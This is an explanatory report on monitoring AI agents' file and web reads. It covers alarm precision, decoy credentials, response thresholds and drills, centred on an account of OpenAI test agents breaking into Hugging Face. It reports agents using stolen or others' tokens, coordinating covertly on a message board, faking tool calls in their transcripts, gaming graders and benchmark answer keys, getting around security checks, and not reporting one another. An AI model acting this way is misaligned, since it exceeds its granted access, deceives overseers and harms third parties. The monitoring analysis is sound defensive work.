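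Claude Code's classifier gives some idea of how well a model can compare an agent's behavior with its task. According to Anthropic, a fast first stage flags 8.5% of ordinary tool calls, and a slower second stage reviews the flagged calls and cuts false alarms to 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raises the share of real overreach that gets through, from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't asked for a force-push.

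The judge needs the user's request. A version given only tool calls caught more overreach, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

These figures cover only actions, because file reads bypass the classifier. If 13,000 reads a day were left after the rules were applied, a 0.4% false-alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms a day. The real number would probably be higher, because the rules would already have removed the easy cases.

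Anthropic has also used a model to judge what an agent reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, in which the agent had web access. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed every transcript for signs that the agent had found an answer on a page discussing the exam. Staff checked the flagged transcripts and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. An improved check later found three cases the original had missed. This judgement was fairly easy, because no exam question gives an agent a legitimate reason to read its published answer.

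In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts. Most were far too long to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis.

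That model often took the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The reviewing model didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

A judge of an agent's reads should receive the user's request, the project's rules and the list of reads, but not the agent's commentary. For each read it accepts, the judge should cite the sentence or log entry that explains the read, so that a person can check some of its decisions.

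### Rival explanations for the same reads

Once a reviewer has found an unexplained read, several causes are possible, and each would leave somewhat different traces:

| Possible cause | What to look for in the log |
|---|---|
| Thoroughness | Wide reading from the start, related to the subject of the task |
| A blocked task | An error or missing tool just before the reading changes direction |
| Prompt injection | An untrusted page or message, read shortly before, that mentions the resource |
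| A goal of the model's own | Unexplained reading with no obstacle, or reading that continues after the task no longer needs it |

In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and then searched environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two similar cases from staff use. In one, the model was asked to open a pull request on GitHub but wasn't logged in, so it found and used a token that it knew belonged to somebody else. In the other, it needed to search an internal knowledge base but had no tool to do so, so it found a Slack token on its computer and used it to post a question to a bot in a public channel from its user's account.

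A pull request requires a login, so the task explains why the agent looked at the user's own GitHub settings, but not why it used another person's token. A blocked task best explains all three cases, because each agent lacked access it needed. Thoroughness explains them less well, since the agents were looking for access rather than more information about the subject. Anthropic's descriptions mention no injected instruction and no use of the tokens beyond the task, which makes the other two causes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

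Anthropic classes the incident-log case as overeager behavior, meaning that the agent wanted to help but went further than its user would have approved. This fits with a blocked task, since the block explains when the search began, and the agent didn't stop and ask because it was overeager. Anthropic also lists honest mistakes as a cause of dangerous actions, but the agent in the GitHub case knew that the token wasn't its user's, which a read log alone couldn't have established.

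An operator can test the explanation by running the same task again with a working login. If the agent makes no such searches in twenty runs, the block caused them. Anthropic's tests with deliberately impossible coding problems support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 50% of them, but on 23% when its instructions told it to report an unreasonable task and not to write code that merely satisfied the tests.

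Anthropic looked for more such cases in its staff's use of Claude Code by having a model check about 10% of the agent's actions. It found occasional aggressive searches for tokens but nothing more worrying. The sampling method matters a great deal for reads. If a suspicious search consists of five reads and the monitor samples each action independently at a 10% rate, it has a 41% chance (`1 − 0.9⁵`) of checking at least one read, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of checking all five. Checking every action in 10% of sessions requires about the same number of checks and keeps each sequence whole.

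BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that test how well an agent can research the web. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that Claude Opus 4.6 realised it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

An agent answering a question about a forgotten footballer would be expected to search for clubs and match reports, but not for the names of AI benchmarks. It may search for benchmarks because it is being thorough or because it is stuck, since the questions are meant to be hard and an agent that has run out of ordinary leads may start to wonder where the question came from. A web page could also have directed the agent to the benchmark, which a reviewer could check by looking at the pages it had just read. An agent that wants a high score for its own sake would read much the same things as one that wants to give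 the user a correct answer.

The log needs to include search queries, because an agent can also come across a leaked answer by accident. The queries show whether it searched for the footballer and happened to see the answer on a results page, or searched for the benchmark by name. Anthropic's improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions in its multi-agent run of BrowseComp, and a reviewer would need the queries to separate the accidents from the deliberate searches.

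All four causes may have contributed to the intrusion at Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent. Agents also read requests from other agents on an unsanctioned message board and may have treated them as instructions, which is close to prompt injection. Many had also adopted the goal of tricking the program they believed would score their work, though nobody had given them that goal.

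### What many sessions show together

Totals across many sessions can reveal a change that no single session would. After the intrusion, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from past training and evaluation runs. It found that out-of-bounds probing of the infrastructure had increased over part of one training run that contributed to the main model. In one training example, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent explored its environment widely until it found a way to take control of the machine. Behavior like this sometimes earned a reward, which would have made the model more likely to repeat it.

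OpenAI measured the increase from the models' reasoning rather than a read log, but an operator could track a similar trend by recording the share of sessions with an unexplained sensitive read. A rise in that share doesn't necessarily mean that the model has changed. OpenAI found that probing was especially common when tools or internet access failed, so a month of server trouble could also raise the share. To tell whether the model has changed, an operator can run every new version on a fixed set of tasks, some of them deliberately blocked. If probing increases on the same tasks in the same environment, the cause is the model.

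Comparing tasks is just as informative. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was far more likely than a solved one to come up:

`(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times`

This is good evidence that agents went looking for outside help mainly when they were stuck, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an impossible task. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work, and agents probably work longest on tasks they can't solve.

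A blocked task explains such reading but doesn't excuse it, and OpenAI still describes the behavior as misaligned. Comparing unexplained reads across tasks helps an operator decide what to fix. If the reads come mostly from a few tasks, the operator should repair those tasks and teach the agent to report when it is blocked. If they are spread evenly over tasks the agent can complete, obstacles aren't the cause, and the operator has more reason to suspect the model.

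### Reading compared with reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring means inspecting a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It is especially useful because a model may state its purpose outright. METR found agents acknowledging in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, then joining it anyway to help the group. OpenAI describes its models as very explicit about their attempts to deceive the automated grader. It says its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it makes this claim in hindsight, having expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

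An agent's reasoning can also distinguish between purposes that would lead to the same reads. Agents searched Hugging Face for material about their tests, which looks like an attempt to steal answers, and OpenAI's report says that they were looking for solutions online. METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same work, lists finding solutions and obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure as less common reasons. METR's account is more convincing because many agents already believed that their tasks were impossible and had found another way to produce the required answers, but lacked a way to make those answers look legitimate.

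Monitoring what an agent reads doesn't depend on the model being candid or on having its reasoning to inspect. Anthropic obtained its reported BrowseComp scores with the model's thinking mode switched off, so the model's searches and page visits were the main evidence of what it was doing. Providers may also withhold the raw reasoning from customers. Even when reasoning is available, it may leave out the real motive. Anthropic found no important cases of this in Claude Opus 4.6, but acknowledges that its tools for studying it are limited.

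A reading monitor could also have detected the message board without interpreting any of the messages. Agents used the board by repeatedly listing folders on a server meant for software packages, which hardly any task would require.

The Hugging Face transcripts give reason not to assume that a record of an agent's actions is more trustworthy than the agent's own words. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, agents had faked tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. The fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests, though it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents seemed to have no inclination to alter their reasoning. METR suggests this could be because OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, in which case agents trained differently might alter theirs. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors receive,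 but it may be referring to different runs from the ones METR examined. A read log is stronger evidence when it comes from a recorder that the agent can't reach.

Anthropic calls its action classifier and chain-of-thought monitoring complementary, and the same is true of reads:

| | Reasoning looks innocent | Reasoning reveals a bad purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **The task explains the reads** | Probably ordinary work | A reading monitor alone would have missed this |
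| **The task doesn't explain the reads** | Check for a block, an injection or a motive left unstated | Strong evidence of misconduct |

How much a reading monitor adds to a reasoning monitor depends on how often both miss the same cases. Suppose the reading monitor misses 40% of misconduct and the reasoning monitor misses 20%. If the misses are independent, the two together miss 8% (`0.4 × 0.2`). If the reading monitor misses every case that the reasoning monitor misses, the two together miss 20%, the same as the reasoning monitor alone.

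A reviewer should judge what an agent read before looking at its reasoning. An agent that takes someone else's token usually gives a fluent explanation of why it had to, and METR's experience suggests that a reviewing model will tend to believe the explanation.

### Where reads can't settle the question

A read log doesn't record what the model already knew. A model that memorised a benchmark's answers during training doesn't need to open the answer key, so a clean log doesn't prove that it solved the problems. An agent that knows where cloud keys are normally stored can go straight to the file, without the failed lookups that would reveal a search.

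The opposite mistake is to assume that an agent needed the answers it read. After Anthropic blocked the leaked sources behind the 11 flagged BrowseComp solutions and reran those questions, the agents still answered 8 of them correctly, so in most cases they apparently could have done without the leaks. Similarly, an agent that read its grading files in AgentSpy's tests may have been able to pass without them.

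Reads are least useful for judging purpose when good and bad purposes require the same files. Suppose a user asks an agent to replace all 40 passwords in a project's settings. An honest agent opens every file that contains a password, and so does an agent that plans to steal them. If both would open the same files in the same order, the reads provide no evidence about whether the agent plans theft. This is the observability limit applied to a single session. The agent's reasoning or a record of what it later sends out might help tell the two apart.

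The operator can also change the job so that the two purposes no longer require reading the same files. With a tool that replaces a password without displaying the old one, an honest agent could finish the work without opening the files, so the task would no longer be a reason to read them.

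## Setting alarms and responding to them

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, and the agent seriously misbehaves in 5 of them. A detector that examines the read log flags 90% of the bad sessions and 0.4% of the others. On an average day, it flags 4.5 bad sessions and 40 others, so only about one in ten of the alerts that reviewers get is real.

The company has also planted decoy credentials. Agents use one in 40% of bad sessions and 0.01% of honest ones, which produces about 3 alerts a day, 2 of them real. The decoys miss more than half of the misconduct, but reviewers should look at decoy alerts first.

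The share of alerts that are real is called precision. It depends on the detection rate *d*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the base rate *b*, which is the share of all sessions that are bad:

`precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)`

When bad sessions are this rare, the ratio of the false-alarm rate *f* to the base rate *b* matters most. The detector's false-alarm rate is eight times the base rate of 0.05%, and the decoys' is a fifth of it.

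Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). In his example, a network produces a million audit records a day, of which 20 belong to attacks. Even if a detector catches all 20, its false-alarm rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% would be real.

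A false-alarm rate means little without its unit. The 0.4% that Anthropic reports for Claude Code's classifier is a rate per tool call. If a detector wrongly flags 0.4% of calls and an honest session has 20 calls, the chance of at least one false alarm in the session is `1 − 0.996²⁰`, or 7.7%. Out of 10,000 honest sessions a day, about 770 would raise a false alarm, compared with 40 if the rate were 0.4% per session.

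Nobody knows the base rate in advance. If the company actually has one bad session every two days, the detector's precision falls to 1% and the decoys' to 17%. The base rate can also jump. In the July 2026 incident, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used an unsanctioned message board. If the total was 30,000, 4% of the sessions were bad, and nine in ten of the detector's alerts would have been real. So once a reviewer confirms one bad session, alerts on other sessions with the same task or credentials deserve much more weight.

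### Combining two alarms

If the detector and the decoys are independent, the 10,000 sessions divide up like this:

| Alarms | Bad sessions per day | Honest sessions per day | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.8 | 0.004 | 99.8% |
| Decoy only | 0.2 | 1.0 | 17% |
| Detector only | 2.7 | 40 | 6% |
| Neither | 0.3 | 9,954 | 0.003% |

The first row is easiest to follow in odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a session is bad are 1 to 1,999. A detector alert multiplies them by 0.9/0.004, or 225, and a decoy alert by 0.4/0.0001, or 4,000. Together they multiply the odds by 900,000, to about 450 to 1. The absence of a detector alert also changes the odds. A decoy alert is real two times in three on average, but only one time in six if the detector has flagged nothing.

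An operator who acts only when both alarms go off will almost never bother an honest user, but will catch just 36% of bad sessions. Acting on either alarm catches 94% but produces 46 alerts a day. It makes more sense to keep every alert and base the review order and the strength of the response on which alarms went off.

These figures hold only if the two alarms go wrong for unrelated reasons. Suppose developers sometimes ask an agent to check a repository for leaked keys that still work. The agent opens many credential files, which sets off the detector, and then tries a decoy key. If such tasks cause half of the decoys' false alarms, honest sessions will set off both alarms about once every two days instead of once every 250 days. Precision for the pair drops from 99.8% to 78%. If they cause all of the decoys' false alarms, precision is 64%, and requiring the detector's alarm as well does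 not improve it.

An operator can use past alerts to check whether the detector and the decoy alarm produce false alarms independently. If they do, the detector should flag about 0.4% of the harmless sessions in which an agent touched a decoy, the same rate as for other harmless sessions. If it flags half of them, the operator should treat the two alarms as one for that kind of task.

Two alarms can also fail together because they rely on the same software. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials from the company's monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't say that the agents used them. But if an agent could switch off the sensors, it could silence every alarm that depends on them.

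### Five responses

An alert doesn't have to end in a shutdown. The operator can choose among responses that cost very different amounts when the alert is false:

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Record: keep the session's full content for longer | One weak signal, such as a few failed lookups | Storage, and more private data on file |
| Review: have a person or a second model examine the session | Any detector alert | Perhaps 20 minutes of a reviewer's time |
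| Ask the user | A sensitive read that the task doesn't explain but the user might | An interruption, and less attention for the next question |
| Pause the session | A used decoy, or an alert that nobody can explain quickly | Lost work and a late result |
| Revoke credentials | Signs that a key has left the session, or that the agent used access nobody gave it | Everything else that uses the key stops until someone replaces it |

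A simple rule shows where the line falls. Let *C* be the cost of responding to an honest session and *H* the harm that the response prevents in a bad one. Responding is worthwhile if the chance that the session is bad is above

`C / (C + H)`

Suppose a pause wastes $20 of work in an honest session and prevents $2,000 of damage in a bad one. The threshold is then about 1%, so even the detector's alerts would justify pausing first and reviewing afterwards, although nine in ten are false. Revoking a shared key might cost $5,000 in stopped programs and prevent $20,000 of damage. That raises the threshold to 20%, so a decoy alert would justify revoking the key but a detector alert wouldn't. *H* covers only harm that can still be prevented, so the *H* for a pause is much smaller if the agent has already uploaded the customer database.

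Asking the user is easy, but it often fails. A background session has no user to ask, and the user may be the person misusing the agent. Users also approve requests too readily, so the question should name the file and the reason for concern. It should appear outside the agent's context window so that it doesn't reveal to the agent what the monitor looks for.

A pause should freeze the session without deleting it, since the machine's memory and files may be the best evidence of what happened. The harness should let the current tool call finish if stopping halfway would do damage, as with a database migration.

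Revoking a key doesn't stop the agents that were using it. METR found that when Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, one agent assumed the errors came from an overloaded server and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that its token no longer worked. Pausing the sessions before revoking the key, or at the same time, is safer. An exposure record can supply the list of sessions and keys.

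### Drills

The detection rate in these calculations is a guess until someone measures it. To measure it, the operator can run test sessions and tell an agent to misbehave harmlessly, for example by opening a fake answer key, trying a decoy password, or listing folders unrelated to its task. Reviewers shouldn't know which sessions are tests, but someone on duty should have a list of them so that staff don't replace every production key in response to a test.

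People who didn't build the detector should write the drills, because a detector can do far worse on new kinds of attack than on familiar ones, as Tavakkoli and colleagues found.

A small drill gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the alarms detect 27 of 30 drill sessions, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 74% and 97%. Measuring the false-alarm rate takes far more sessions. If an alarm never goes off in *n* honest sessions, the operator can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below about `3/n`. Confirming a rate below 0.01% therefore takes 30,000 honest sessions without an alarm, or three days of the example company's work.

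A drill should also time each step: from the first sensitive read to the alert, from the alert to when a person opens it, and from then to pausing the agent and to revoking the key. The slowest case matters more than the average. Some drills should fall on weekends, because OpenAI's alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, and the intruding agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend.

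The time before an alert can be a misleading measure when agents work fast. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, suggests replaying the published record of that attack against a company's own detectors and counting the actions before the first alert. The same detectors should then run on an ordinary day's jobs, because an alarm that goes off at action 50 is no use if it also goes off during routine data processing.

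Finally, some drills should include a plausible innocent explanation for the alert. For example, a reviewer might get an alert that an agent is scanning the network and be told that the agent is taking part in a security test. The drill then measures whether the reviewer asks if the test explains everything the agent did. OpenAI's staff faced almost the same question in June 2026.

### The warnings OpenAI had

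The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. They were not supposed to have direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package server that they shared with many other agents.

On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking for a file it needed. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that someone had left the file out of the task by accident. Other agents found the note and added their own. By May 26, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

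OpenAI doesn't say how the team interpreted this or whom it told, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. A good read log could have revealed the board two weeks sooner. The more serious failure was that, after a team had noticed the problem, the information apparently didn't reach the people who could act on it.

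On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons. Port scanning may have looked normal for agents in a hacking test, where most such alerts are probably harmless. But the test didn't explain why agents were leaving each other notes or going through a package server to reach other machines. The responders had these facts, so better judgement would have helped more than better logs.

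They seem to have missed that, the evening before, agents had gained administrator access to the server and created two administrator accounts. The server's list of accounts would have shown this. Stopping the run would have lost some computing time and delayed one evaluation. Instead, the agents kept control of the server for another eight days.

The agents' activity overloaded the package server late on July 4, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5. This time, responders found the unauthorised administrator account and other changes. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They also blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the vendor.

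This was a competent response to a software flaw. But the agents had looked for a flaw because many of them had impossible tasks, and neither the tasks nor the models had changed when cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, and they had a new message board that afternoon.

The July responders could have learned about the first board from the log of what agents had read from the old server, or from the staff who had investigated on June 27. But OpenAI had not collected the earlier alerts in one record, and nobody had the job of asking why the agents kept doing this.

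OpenAI's report describes no alert from July 8 to 18, a period that includes the whole intrusion at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the monitoring was inadequate because it never alerted the researchers running the evaluation. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked at least one agent's attempt to reach the internet before the agent found another way. A log of blocked attempts would have recorded it.

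Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. On July 17, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's agents had found 14 working Hugging Face tokens on July 10 and posted them to the message board. Searching the agents' reads for Hugging Face's name could have found the tokens within minutes, but apparently nobody had a reason to look.

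At 12:03 UTC on July 19, the monitoring tool flagged unusual calls by accounts belonging to the package server. Agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The alert came before the secrets were exposed, but it pointed to the server's accounts, and staff only later connected it to the evaluation. A log that tied each request to a session and a task would have helped most.

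On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same intrusion. An exposure record would have listed the credentials ten days earlier.

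Stopping everything took longer than identifying it. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the model family by July 23, but on July 29 it found one more version still handling a little traffic. An operator needs a complete inventory of sessions to be able to pause them all.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which a language model separates security signals from everyday noise. Several of these signals together revealed the intrusion. According to Hatagale, however, the system didn't rate the alert as serious enough to page the on-call team, which delayed the response. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes the missing step as correlation between the signals, but agrees that the alert's severity stayed too low. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal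 pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from July 9 to July 13. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation of how it did this. During its response, Hugging Face copied some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine they had used as a base and matched them with its own platform's logs. Without the logs from that machine, the record would have been much less complete.

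Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agents' actions in the Hugging Face attack failed. This made the attack noisier and harder to follow. Hugging Face's staff, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, had to connect thousands of weak signals while the agents kept trying new routes. Failed attempts are useful evidence that somebody is exploring, but they don't show which attempt worked.

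The logs showed which customer data the agents had opened, which was what customers cared about most. The agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking exercises, and some records of search queries. The company's network records ruled out a bulk copy of its internal database. But an ordinary text search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, because the agents had encoded much of what they moved. An investigator who relied on that search alone would have left the rest off the list of credentials to replace.

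Hugging Face used language models to do investigative work in hours that would normally have taken days. The first models it tried, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Any operator that plans to use a model for investigations should test it on similar logs during a drill.

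### What the agents did about each other

METR and Redwood Research found that none of the agents reported the others. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, over 90% took part. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human.

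Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others didn't see a way to report, and one noted that it had no user to notify. A reporting tool in every session would remove that obstacle, although it is unclear how many of the agents would have used it.

The agents often reasoned about getting around automated security checks, usually because a check had blocked their next step. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people. This is a reason to pair each block with an alert that the agent can't see, since a persistent agent may try to get around the block but the alert doesn't obstruct it.

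The investigation also shows why evidence should be copied early to a place the agents can't reach. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out. METR and Redwood didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the above account of the alerts comes mostly from OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI hired, helped check the key findings.

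### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is adding sensors to the machines that run its research workloads to detect unusual activity and agents that gain extra privileges. OpenAI doesn't say whether the sensors record file reads. It is also adding decoys, which it calls deception-based tripwires, and automated probes that regularly test whether the controls work. A new tool will let responders stop every evaluation of a given type, or every session that uses a given agent, at once.

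OpenAI now monitors the chain of thought of its most capable models during training and evaluation runs. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity appearing, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

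Under the rule, someone now needs a reason to let a run continue, which was the default on June 27. If the two limits had applied to the July 19 alert and responders had known which runs to pause, they would have paused them by about 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

A large group of agents can still do a lot in half an hour. noze reports that Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on July 11, the busiest day, or about 160 every half hour. The rule also depends on good precision. The example company's detector would produce an alert every 32 minutes, so if each took the full 30 minutes to settle, someone would have to work on alerts around the clock. A rule like this suits decoys and combined alarms better than a detector whose alerts are wrong nine times in ten.

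The term "false alarm" also needs a definition. The June 27 alert was accurate, because agents were sweeping ports, but a responder could still have dismissed it as normal for a hacking test. A stricter standard would be to call an alarm false only if the task explains everything the alert turned up. OpenAI is drafting a list of behaviors that staff must always escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

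OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents were back on the internet more than three days before they first extracted data from a Hugging Face server, and their reasoning was often explicit.

But this tests the monitor only on the case that everybody had already studied, and OpenAI doesn't report how many other runs it would have flagged. A monitor that paged the team about every evaluation would also pass. A fairer test would set the monitor's settings in advance, run it on several months of other sessions and count how often it paged the team, then try it on misconduct that its developers hadn't seen.

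Staff had already received an accurate alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and another on July 5, six days before it. The page would have been a third warning, and it would have helped only if they had responded differently. An explicit statement of intent from the agents might have persuaded them, and the 30-minute rule might have forced a pause. OpenAI can test how staff would respond by repeating the June 27 alert as a drill without telling them it is one.
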